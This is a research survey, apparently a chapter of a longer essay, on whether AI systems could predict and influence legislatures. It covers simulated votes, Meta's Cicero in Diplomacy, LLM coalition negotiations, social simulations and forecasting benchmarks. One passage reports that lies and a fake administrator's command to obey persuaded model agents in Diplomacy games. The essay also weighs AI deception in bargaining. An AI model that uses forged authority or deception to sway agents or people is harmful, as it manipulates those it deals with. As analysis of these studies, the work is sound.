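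The European Parliament study contains examples of correlated errors. The agents predicted that the European People's Party, the largest group, would support new rules on driving licences, air quality and emissions from heavy vehicles, but most of its members opposed all three. When a simulation gets a group's position wrong, it can get more than a hundred votes wrong at once, and good predictions about individual rebels won't make up for that.

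### Proposals outside the record

All of these systems are trained or tested on votes that somebody decided to hold. Leaders usually avoid votes they expect to lose, and they bargain before the ones they do hold. The record therefore contains few of the proposals that died in committee or that leaders refused to schedule. A legislative hacker has to work out whether a proposal can reach the floor, and a model that predicts floor votes very well may be unable to predict that.

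Researchers narrow the record further when they choose which votes to study. Kreutner and colleagues selected proposals that had their own press release and debate. This excluded the EU's migration and asylum laws, which Parliament had debated as a package. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' choices with legislators' on 1,221 floor votes in Congress. It left out procedural and committee votes on the grounds that giving a model enough context for them is much more difficult. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of ideology, but the calendar-day clause was part of a procedural resolution, and riders often enter bills in committee.

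A procedural hack is also hard to place on a left-right line. Most of the House resolution of March 2025 read like an ordinary rule for debating a funding bill. When the clause containing the hack came back in February 2026, some members were voting on whether to allow the manoeuvre again, and a position on a left-right line would not show that.

None of these studies tested how simulated legislators respond to a trick they have seen before. In the nearest experiment, Kreutner and colleagues replaced the speeches about each proposal with invented speeches taking the opposite side. The agents for the centre-left and liberal groups mostly kept their votes, while those for the far left and far right changed theirs much more often. Without any persona, the same model had supported 43 of the 47 proposals, and they concluded that it has trouble maintaining views that differ from its own leanings.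 A lobbyist who tested a manoeuvre on these agents could easily be misled into thinking that its strongest opponents were the easiest to persuade.

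## Bargaining and coalitions: Cicero and simulated party negotiations

Besides predicting how members will vote on a fixed proposal, a legislative hacker has to choose its own moves based on those predictions and win over the people whose help it needs. The clearest example of a program that planned around real people's likely actions and won their help is Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues described it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022).

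In Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power on the eve of the First World War. They compete for 34 supply centres on a map, and anyone who controls 18 wins. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then submit their orders simultaneously. One player's unit can support another player's attack, so much of the talk is about who will help whom, but promises are not binding.

### Why Cicero learned from people

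AlphaGo became very strong by playing against itself. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a strategy that no opponent beats on average. That guarantee disappears once players need allies. For example, two programs that learned to drive together might settle on the left-hand side of the road, which would fail in France, where people drive on the right. Meta's researchers had found a similar problem in Diplomacy without messages. A self-play program was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did badly with several human players, because its play didn't fit what human allies expected.

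Cicero therefore started from a record of human play: 125,261 online games, of which 40,408 included conversations, with about 12.9 million messages. It went through five steps each time it planned a turn:

1. A model trained on human games estimated how likely each player was to give each possible set of orders, based on the board and the conversation so far.
2. A planning program adjusted these estimates to allow for the players' interests.
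3. The planner chose the orders that would do best against the predicted orders of the other six.
4. A language model wrote messages to fit the plan.
5. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or gave too much away.

Cicero repeated the planning whenever it sent or received a message.

### The penalty for departing from human play

In the second step, the planner assumed that each player i was trying to maximise

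U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here π_i is the player's policy, meaning the probability of each possible set of orders, and π_−i stands for everyone else's policies. The first term, u_i, is the value the player can expect. τ_i is the policy that the model of human play predicts, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

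D_KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a) / τ(a)], summed over the possible actions a

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a)e^(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's expected value.

Suppose people in Italy's position keep a promise to Austria 80 per cent of the time. Keeping it is worth 0.4 to Italy, and breaking it is worth 0.5.

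| λ | Predicted chance that Italy keeps its promise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78% |
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% |

With a large λ, the planner predicts that Italy will behave much as people usually do, and with a small λ, that Italy will take any advantage available. Cicero used a range of λ values for the other players and a very small one, 0.003, for its own choice. It therefore predicted that others would act like people, but could depart from human habits itself when it found a better move.

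In one of the researchers' examples, Cicero played France and offered England a truce. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85 per cent chance that the English fleet would retreat, and withdrew its own. When England replied angrily, Cicero predicted an attack, so it sent its fleet against Edinburgh and kept its armies on the coast to defend. When England agreed only if France abandoned two valuable positions, Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept its armies where they were, because the full deal would have left it too exposed. Cicero judged such offers by weighing what the other player had said against what that player stood to gain, without a separate mechanism for detecting lies.

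The planner also had to allow for the possibility that other players were coordinating in conversations it couldn't see. It first predicted each rival's moves separately, using only that rival's messages with Cicero. It then sampled 1,000 combinations of moves and gave more weight to those that fitted together. Undecided legislators who all follow the same faction leader pose the same problem.

Before writing a message, Cicero listed the orders that the recipient was reasonably likely to give and picked the one that would help Cicero most. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, very small by today's standards, then wrote a message consistent with that order and Cicero's own. In a legislature, this would be like asking a wavering member for the most useful favour she might plausibly grant.

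### How well Cicero did, and why

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The opponents didn't know they were playing a program, and only one mentioned suspecting it, in a chat after a game. Negotiation lasted five minutes per turn, which probably helped hide Cicero's mistakes.

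Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, asked how much of this success came from talking. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played alongside several copies of Cicero, knowing that a program was taking part. The people entered their planned orders before negotiating, and the researchers counted persuasion as successful if a player then adopted a suggestion that hadn't been in the plan. People succeeded in 21.1 per cent of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in only 10.9 per cent of its attempts to persuade people.

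Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games. But it occupied 99 of the 168 seats, so if everyone had been equally good and every game had produced one winner, it would have won about 14. The comparison by country is better evidence of its skill. Playing Austria, for example, Cicero averaged 7.9 supply centres at the end of a game, while people averaged 1.0.

In a separate experiment with 180 games between copies of Cicero, the best form of messaging added about 0.2 supply centres, and the true effect could have been zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Messages might matter more with human opponents, but this result and the persuasion results suggest that Cicero won mainly through tactics. Those tactics included predicting what people would do, so the finding casts more doubt on Cicero's ability to persuade people than on its ability to predict them.

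People also suspected more of Cicero's messages of being lies (14.4 per cent) than of each other's (7.1 per cent), even though Cicero broke its commitments less often than they did.

### Unexpected moves

Anchoring Cicero to human play penalizes rarer moves more heavily but doesn't rule out novelty. With λ at 0.003, the penalty for a move that people would make once in a million times is only about 0.04 units of value, so Cicero could still choose such a move if it were good enough.

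Meta's Diplodocus did surprise experts. It plays Diplomacy without messages and was also trained with a penalty for departing from human play. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, recalls a game in which Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centres early. Players would often treat this as an act of war, but Diplodocus finished in an extremely strong position. Zijlstra also says its ideas influenced his own play.

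This is the same kind of novelty that AlphaGo showed, a legal move that experienced people had learned to avoid. A hacker would struggle to predict the response to such a move. A model of human play has little data on how people react to moves they seldom make, so its predictions are least reliable just after a surprising one.

### Ordinary language models at the board

Cicero needed years of specialised data. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose language models on the full game without training them on such data. In the main test, each model played France 20 times against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2 did best. The game software rejected 6 to 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid, even though the instructions listed every legal move.

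Those models are more than a year old, and part of their weakness came from the instructions. Devstral-Small won three games out of ten as France with the basic instructions and nine out of ten when Duffy and colleagues urged it to attack instead of playing passively.

They also tested persuasion. A model playing Turkey had to win over six hostile powers, all played by the model Mistral-Small. Lies and apologies worked much better than appeals to reason or fairness. A fake administrator's command to obey worked about as often as the best of these methods and changed the recipient's attitude more than twice as much. A program that practised on simulated senators might learn to rely on such commands, which wouldn't work on real senators.

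No people took part in these games, so they don't measure how well language models predict human players. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) labelled messages from human games with eight tactics, such as reassurance and discussion of specific moves. They then used the labels to predict whether a player would gain supply centres, and were correct about 61 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 50. The link is modest, and may exist partly because players who are doing well have more people to talk to. Language models also used a different mix of tactics from people, though training on human games narrowed the gap.

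### Simulated coalition talks

Negotiations between parties are closer to lawmaking. When no party wins a majority, several may agree to govern together and set out their plans in a coalition agreement. Each party's manifesto, its published list of promises, roughly records what it wanted at the start, and the coalition agreement shows which of those aims the parties kept.

*Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents* (Moghimifar, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats coalition negotiation as a prediction task. It covers two governing parties in each of six countries (Austria, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, the Netherlands and Portugal) between 2011 and 2013. For each of about 18,800 manifesto statements, a model had to predict whether the coalition agreement included it fully, partly or not at all. GPT-4 produced the answers counted as correct by comparing the documents, and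 no human experts checked them.

Two agents, one per party, negotiated over each statement for up to three rounds. They could support it, oppose it, rewrite it, or give way on something they had opposed earlier. Between rounds, each agent received a written critique of its performance. Moghimifar and colleagues compared this setup with open-ended negotiation and with a simple classifier that made its prediction from the statement alone.

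Each method's score is its macro F1, the equally weighted average of its F1 scores for the three answers. A rule that always gives the same answer can't score above 33 out of 100.

| Method, using GPT-3.5 | Average over the 12 parties |
|---|---|
| Structured negotiation | 46.5 |
| Open-ended negotiation | 46.3 |
| Classifier without negotiation | 45.7 |

Moghimifar and colleagues concluded that the simple classifier did worse because it missed the dynamics of negotiation. The averages give that conclusion little support, since structured negotiation did better than the classifier for seven parties and worse for five. The negotiation method also had an advantage, because part of the feedback to its agents depended on how closely their results matched the real agreement. The simulation left out how many seats each party held, which affects how much a party can demand. And since the real agreements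 were about a decade old, GPT-3.5 may well have been trained on text about them.

### The Flemish coalition of 2019

*Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) simulated a three-party negotiation in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. Ordinary chat models tend to be agreeable and neutral, which makes them poor partisans, so the researchers trained a separate version of Google's Gemma 3 for each party. They trained each model first to speak as its party, using the party's manifesto, and then to prefer partisan answers over neutral or hostile ones. During the talks, each agent could look up relevant passages in its own manifesto.

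The largest party, the Flemish nationalist N-VA, also supplied the formateur, the politician who leads coalition talks and drafts the agreement. For each of 22 subjects, the formateur collected the parties' positions and revised a draft over four rounds. The researchers ran the whole negotiation three times and used another language model to compare the resulting provisions with the real 2019 agreement.

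| Provisions in the simulated agreements | Share |
|---|---|
| Present in the real agreement | 9.9% |
| Partly present | 35.9% |
| Absent | 54.2% |

The simulation matched the real agreement's themes better than its details. Many of the simulated provisions that were absent from the real agreement contained invented budgets, deadlines or institutions, such as a target of spending 1.15 per cent of national income on education. Only about one in a hundred simulated provisions on finance and the budget was fully present in the real agreement. Some provisions contradicted it, such as one to strengthen the anti-discrimination body Unia, which the real parties had agreed to wind down.

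Of the provisions that combined demands from different parties, 14.2 per cent were fully present in the real agreement, compared with 13.9 per cent of those that one party had carried through intact. This is a small sign that the simulated bargaining produced plausible compromises. But Van Mulders and colleagues reported no results for untrained agents or for a simple list of the three manifestos' promises, so we can't tell what the negotiation added. They also didn't measure how much of the real agreement the simulation missed. And they took the 22 subjects from that agreement, which a real forecaster wouldn't have had.

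The missing details matter more to a legislative hacker than the matching themes, because microlegislation consists of details. A forecast that the parties will "do something about education" doesn't show whether they will accept a particular clause.

### Proposing something that others will accept

Other recent work simplifies the politics to study bargaining itself. In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025), by Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, an AI mediator suggests compromise texts to pairs of coalitions, and agents vote on whether to join a new coalition around each text. The process ends when one coalition has a majority. In the basic version, an agent accepts a compromise if it is closer to the agent's ideal point than the status quo is, much as in the spatial model. This approach can help a mediator find common ground, but these agents never refuse a good offer to punish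 whoever made it.

*NomicLaw* (2025) had language models propose laws and vote on them, with points for getting a proposal accepted. Groups of ten different models voted for their own proposals much less often than groups made up of a single model, and their alliances varied about a quarter more. This result describes how models treat each other, and there is no real legislature to compare it with.

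An experiment with simple payoffs exposed a more basic weakness. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had a language model play three representatives, each trying to do best for its own group. One representative proposed one of four plans, and a single no vote could block it. Two of the plans benefited all three groups, so a random choice would have picked one of them half the time. The proposer, a Qwen model, picked one in 6 of 60 games, although it was given all the payoffs and reminded that it needed three yes votes.

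The voters approved every plan that benefited everyone, and any representative whose group stood to lose voted no. When Ali also showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number of agreements rose to 31 out of 60, about what random choice would give. The model had the information it needed to foresee the vetoes but mostly failed to use it. Stronger models may do better, but the experiment shows why a system that predicts votes well when asked won't necessarily use those predictions when it drafts a proposal.

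The voting rule also changed the results. In an earlier set of games with GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 proposals passed under majority rule, all at one group's expense. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited everyone.

People sometimes exploit a weak partner less than theory predicts. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports laboratory experiments in which proposers moved towards equal shares as the game became more complex. One reason was that the other players couldn't tell how strong their positions were and started to care more about fairness. A machine built to assume pure self-interest would offer too little and lose the vote. Cicero's penalty for departing from human play is meant to prevent this mistake, provided there are enough human examples to learn from.

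### From a board game to a legislature

Diplomacy's rules stay the same throughout a game, and software can list every legal order and work out the result, so Cicero never had to invent a new type of move or predict how a referee would interpret it. House leaders did both when they declared that days were not calendar days. Rules that members can change give a human hacker more openings, but they hurt a planner like Cicero, which can only choose among moves already defined. A language model could suggest new types of move, but the planner would still need a way to estimate their value.

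The players' goals are also much clearer in the game. Everyone wants supply centres, so the researchers could use self-play to estimate how good a position was for each player. Legislators want some mixture of good policy, re-election and favour with their leaders, and outsiders have to guess the proportions. Tom McClintock, for example, was sceptical of tariffs but voted to block votes on them. A machine that is wrong about members' goals will plan badly even if its search is perfect.

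The size of a legislature is less of an obstacle than one might expect. Diplomacy's seven players form 21 pairs, while the 435 House members form 94,395, far too many for Cicero's method of studying each relationship separately. But parties make the problem much simpler, because in a typical vote a planner could treat most members as following their leaders and concentrate on the few who are wavering. Software can also keep track of more conversations than any lobbyist can. Finally, legislators often announce their positions before a vote, which gives a machine time to correct its forecast, whereas Diplomacy players reveal their orders simultaneously.

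Cicero's league games took about two hours, and players couldn't see each other's usernames, so a betrayed ally couldn't recognise Cicero in the next game. If a lobbyist deceives a committee chair, she will still be there next year and may tell her colleagues. Cicero planned its messages around the current turn without considering how they would affect a relationship over time, which would be a serious handicap in a legislature.

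An AI system can learn from the years of votes and speeches that long political careers leave behind. But Congress has no public record comparable to the Diplomacy data, which linked what players said in private to what they then did, across tens of thousands of games with the same rules.

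## Predicting groups: simulated societies and forecasting tournaments

An AI system that can't learn from records of private bargaining could try to predict a legislature's decisions in two other ways. It could simulate the members, let them influence each other and see what they decide. Or it could estimate the result from news, history and statistics, as human forecasters do, without simulating the members. In September 2026 a system of the second kind won a public forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. Simulated societies still have trouble reproducing how people behave in simple games.

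### How a simulated society runs

Social scientists have built models of this sort since the early 1970s, when the economist Thomas Schelling showed that even a slight preference for neighbours of one's own group can produce heavily segregated neighbourhoods. Schelling wrote the rule that his simulated residents followed. In newer simulations, a language model decides what each agent does. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, describe the usual components, which work together roughly like this:

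1. The researchers give each agent a persona, such as an age, a job and some opinions. They may invent it or take it from a real person's survey answers.
2. In each round, the program tells the agent what its neighbours or discussion partners have just said or done.
3. The program adds relevant entries from the agent's memory, a log of earlier rounds.
4. The language model produces the agent's next message, choice or opinion.
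5. The program records the result and starts the next round.

The researchers specify the agents but not the group's behaviour, which develops over the rounds. An error in the first round affects how every other agent behaves in the second, so errors can build up in a way they can't in a survey.

### Cooperation

Public goods games test whether a group can work together when each member would gain by leaving the work to others. In the version used in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), ten players start with 10 tokens each and decide how much to put into a shared pool. The organiser triples the pool and divides it equally among them. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 30 tokens. But a player who keeps his tokens while the other nine contribute everything ends with 37, his own 10 plus a tenth of 270. Legislators face a similar temptation when their party has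 to pass an unpopular measure and each would rather let colleagues vote for it.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) notes that when people play a game in which they contribute to a shared pool, their contributions tend to start fairly high and fall as the game goes on. It found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, become free-riders, meaning that they benefit from the pool without contributing. Early GPT models erred in the opposite direction and were more cooperative than people on average, according to one of the 15 comparisons of models and people listed in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026). Another comparison used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. The better a model was at reasoning, the closer its play came to the theoretical solution and the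 further it moved from what people really do. More capable models were generally better at predicting survey answers, but they may be worse at imitating people in games of strategy.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* also found no published comparison for two games that economists often use as simple models of lobbying. In a Tullock contest, each side's chance of winning depends on its share of the total spending. In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins, but all bidders pay what they bid.

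*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of whether agents can stand in for a real group. The study used LLM agents to repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people had played a Prisoner's Dilemma on a network. Each player chose one move per round and played it against all their neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and all other combinations earned the player nothing. A player with three cooperating neighbours earned 21 points by cooperating and 30 by defecting. The moves appeared as "green" and "brown", which made it harder for the models to recognise the game.

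One network was a regular grid in which each player had four neighbours. In the other, some players had two neighbours and some had as many as sixteen. Each network also had a version in which the connections were reshuffled every round.

| Network | People: average cooperation | People: spread | Agents: average cooperation | Agents: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
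| Uneven | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Grid, reshuffled | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Uneven, reshuffled | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

The spread is the standard deviation between individuals, in percentage points. The agents' averages are roughly similar to the human ones, and their cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. This agreement is partly due to selection, because Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues had tried nine models on the grid and kept the one that came closest to the human data, a version of Llama 4. The agents also cooperated about equally on the two fixed networks. People had done the same, contrary to the theory of the time. This match is more impressive because the researchers had not chosen the model for it.

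Individually, the agents matched people poorly. They differed from each other too little, as simulated survey participants also do. In at least two of the four conditions, a population in which everyone cooperated with the same fixed probability came closer to the human distribution than the agents did (although that baseline used the real average, which a forecaster wouldn't know). The agents also reacted to their neighbours differently from people. On the grid, when an agent had just defected, having more cooperative neighbours shifted its chance of cooperating in the opposite direction from a person's. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random made some of the fluctuations more realistic, but did not correct how the agents reacted to their neighbours.

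### Opinions, deliberation and networks

Simulated groups tend to agree too much. For *DEBATE* (2025), 2,788 Americans in 697 groups discussed 107 topics over several rounds and gave their private opinions. Groups of language models in the same roles converged much more strongly than the people had. Training small models on the human discussions reduced this excess convergence, including on topics left out of that training, but the trained models' opinions still changed differently from people's.

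*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found a likely reason in debates between people and chatbots that held the opposite view. Compared with reading fixed statements, debating changed people's opinions by 0.12 points on the rating scale, which could easily be chance. The chatbots moved by 1.2 points. If simulated senators change position this readily, a hacker who tests a proposal on them will see a consensus that would not form among real senators.

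A hacker couldn't fix this just by making every agent more stubborn. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built agents from the records of real participants in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll, in which a panel of citizens studied and debated whether to complete two nuclear reactors. The agents failed to reproduce the participants' opinions in the first survey, before any deliberation. During the deliberation, they gave too little weight to arguments attributed to their peers. So agents can be too easy to persuade in one setting and too hard to persuade in another, and it isn't obvious which error a simulated committee would make.

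Simulations can also exaggerate how much people copy one another. Larooij and Törnberg cite a simulation of Reddit in which an early like or dislike influenced later reactions to a comment more strongly than it does among people. The same error would make a simulated party's members more likely than a real party's to rush to follow one another.

Researchers have also let agents choose their own connections. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) found that well-connected agents attracted still more connections, a familiar pattern in human networks. The resemblance is weak evidence that the agents behave like people, because the pattern has been famous since 1999 and any large language model will have been trained on text about it. Törnberg and Uitermark (2026), in *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*, call this problem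 "theory leakage".

### Why nearly correct individuals can give the wrong result

The Prisoner's Dilemma study found that a model can be roughly right about a group while being wrong about the individuals in it. A model can also be roughly right about the individuals and wrong about the group. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated this with a riot in which each person joins once enough others have joined. The same reasoning applies to a party revolt.

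Suppose ten members of the majority dislike a bill but are afraid to be alone in opposing it. Each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must have come out against the bill before he or she will do so. The first member has a threshold of 0, the second of 1, and so on up to 9 for the tenth. If D_t is the number of rebels at step t, then

D_(t+1) = the number of members whose threshold is at most D_t

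The first member comes out against the bill when no one else has. That is enough for the second to join, and then the third, until all ten have rebelled.

Now suppose a simulation gets nine thresholds exactly right and puts the remaining one too high by a single colleague.

| Member with the wrong threshold | Rebels the simulation predicts | Actual rebels |
|---|---|---|
| First (1 instead of 0) | 0 | 10 |
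| Second (2 instead of 1) | 1 | 10 |
| Fifth (5 instead of 4) | 4 | 10 |
| Tenth (10 instead of 9) | 9 | 10 |

If the leaders can lose three votes and still win, a small error about the second member could lead to a prediction of victory when the real result would be a heavy defeat. The same error about the tenth member makes no practical difference. An error in the other direction would also be harmless in this example, because the revolt would still spread to all ten members.

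Too little variety makes the prediction even worse. A simulation could get the average threshold right, at 4.5, but give the ten members thresholds of 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6. Nobody would then be willing to go first, so the simulation would predict no revolt.

Examples like Granovetter's are deliberately fragile. If three members would rebel whatever anyone else did, the prediction would depend much less on the exact thresholds of the others. Party leaders can also interrupt a revolt by postponing the vote or winning over the first rebel. Still, the example shows why high average accuracy doesn't guarantee a correct prediction for the group. A hacker mostly needs accurate information about the few members who might start a revolt or keep it going.

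### How rarely anyone checks

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that used interacting language-model agents to represent human behaviour. Subjective judgment was the only evidence of realism in 15 of them and the main evidence in 22. Typically, either the researchers, paid online workers or another language model judged whether the simulation seemed believable. About half the studies included some objective comparison with outside data, which Larooij and Törnberg consider progress over older agent-based models.

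Even those comparisons often tested the wrong thing. A study of how a social media algorithm affects users might check whether the simulated posts read like real ones, although its results depend on what people share and whom they follow. A study of a simulated legislature would make the same mistake if it checked whether the speeches were realistic but not whether the members followed the lead of the same colleagues as in real life.

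Most of the studies also ran their simulation only once, although the same agents can behave differently each time. One reason is the cost of calls to a language model. Larooij and Törnberg give an example in which 100 agents each have 10 interactions in each of 100 steps, which takes 100,000 calls. At June 2025 prices, one run cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with a more capable one. A thousand runs, enough to vary two settings properly, would therefore cost $5,000 or $100,000. (The review gives the larger figure as $500,000, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) A lobbying firm could afford these sums for an important bill more easily than most university departments could.

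*War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023), which simulated the world wars with agents for the countries involved, argued that traditional social theories simplify reality even more than simulations do, and that simulations are valuable because large experiments on societies are so difficult. This is a reasonable defence of using simulations to explore ideas, but it is less convincing for prediction, because a language model's training data includes accounts of how both wars began. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) replied to sceptics that theoretical arguments have limits and that rigorous empirical testing has to settle the matter. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) supported using simulations within stated limits. There is little disagreement left about the need for testing, and tests with real groups have so far supported the simulated averages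 more than the processes behind them.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasters don't need to reproduce the process at all. They give a probability that something will happen, and somebody scores it once the answer is known. The usual measure is the Brier score, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025) defines as the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

B = (1/n) Σ (p_i − o_i)²

Here p_i is the probability given to event i, o_i is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and n is the number of events. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a House rule an 80 per cent chance of passing. If it passes, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and if it fails, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

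Scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare. If 3 per cent of bills become law, giving every bill a 3 per cent chance produces a Brier score of about 0.03, which looks excellent but requires no knowledge of any particular bill. ForecastBench, a continuously updated test of AI forecasting, therefore adjusts its scores for the difficulty of the questions. According to Epoch AI, its scale now runs from 0 for a forecaster who is as wrong as possible, through 50 for an uninformed guess, to 100 for a perfect forecaster. The published figures fit the formula 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score.

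### Models against skilled forecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions. Some of its questions, such as whether an interest rate will rise, come from databases. Others come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and are more likely to concern politics or one-off events.

In the original *ForecastBench* (2024) results, superforecasters scored 0.096 and the best language model scored 0.122, about the same as the general public. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that models would catch up in late 2026. They may have caught up slightly earlier. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported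 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on the market questions.

The main weakness of this comparison is that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions that the AI systems answered. It planned to collect fresh human forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the human participants worked separately and under severe time pressure, although superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but both points are about the test's design and don't depend on who makes them. By its figures, superforecasters still had a clear lead on market questions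 in April 2026 (0.039 against 0.059), so the position changed quickly.

A second weakness, which matters more for legislative hacking, is that ForecastBench can give systems the current market price, which already combines the opinions of many people. Good Judgment cites the benchmark's finding that GPT-4.5's predictions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. The forum analyst Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by 11 August 2026 none of the 527 forecasters tested, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the price after accounting for the number of comparisons. Copying the market is therefore a very strong baseline. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* compared several methods on 400 past questions, and only one was significantly better than a baseline that used no language model, just the crowd's estimate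 or, where there was no crowd, historical data. Nobody runs a market on whether a committee will notice a particular sentence in a funding bill, so a legislative hacker would have no price to copy.

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth. The questions included the price of oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

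That result is remarkable, but it doesn't establish that AI systems are better than the best people. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the cup covered only four months. It also rewarded forecasters for staying close for longest, which presumably favours a program that can check the news at any hour. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compared recent tournaments to exhibition matches. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's chosen professionals beat the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025. In February 2026 Metaculus still rated the professionals ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

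Models don't seem to be particularly weak at forecasting politics. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), every model scored better on politics and governance than on economics and finance, though the political questions may have been easier. Legislation is only a small part of this evidence. The data-centre question in the Metaculus Cup involved lawmaking, but neither the cup's ranking nor ForecastBench's main scores separate legislative questions from the rest. The 68 predictions that Le and colleagues recorded in advance will be a more direct test.

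A hack usually requires several events in a row. If a provision has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each of four independent stages, it survives all four only 41 per cent of the time. Models in 2024 were bad at this kind of question. When ForecastBench added combinations of events to its other questions, the gap between the best model and the superforecasters widened, with overall scores of 0.130 for GPT-4o and 0.076 for the superforecasters (lower is better). Current models are unlikely to be so weak at basic probability, but working out how the stages depend on each other still takes political judgement.

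### From a forecast to an intervention

Forecasters in these tournaments predict what will happen while they look on. A hacker needs to know what will happen *because of* a move that the hacker makes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes three kinds of question, which can be put in legislative terms:

- An ordinary forecast: will this bill pass?
- A conditional forecast: if the bill contains the clause, will it pass?
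- A causal forecast: would adding the clause change whether it passes?

The second and third are easy to confuse. In a hypothetical chamber, leaders controlled a hundred past bills and usually attached a controversial clause only when they were sure of their majority.

| | With the clause | Without the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Safe majority | 38 of 40 passed (95%) | 10 of 10 passed (100%) |
| Shaky majority | 1 of 5 passed (20%) | 27 of 45 passed (60%) |
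| All bills | 39 of 45 passed (87%) | 37 of 55 passed (67%) |

Bills with the clause passed more often, so a conditional forecast that knew nothing else about a bill should be higher if the bill contained it. Yet the clause reduced the chance of passing in both rows. To find its effect, we have to hold the size of the majority fixed:

P(pass | do(clause)) = Σ P(pass | clause, z) P(z), summed over the kinds of majority z

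The notation do(clause), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that somebody attaches the clause whatever the circumstances. Half the bills had safe majorities, so the result is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5, or about 58 per cent. Without the clause it is 80 per cent. A lobbyist who relied on the bottom row would pay to have the clause attached and lower the bill's chances by 22 points. (This assumes that the size of the majority is the only relevant difference between the bills.)

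According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before the Metaculus result and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts it consulted thought that the systems had since improved but were still worse at this than superforecasters. But AI systems can work through hundreds of combinations of circumstances, which would exhaust a person, so they can hold many more things fixed than the size of the majority. At least one company does something like this, although no study has measured how well it works.

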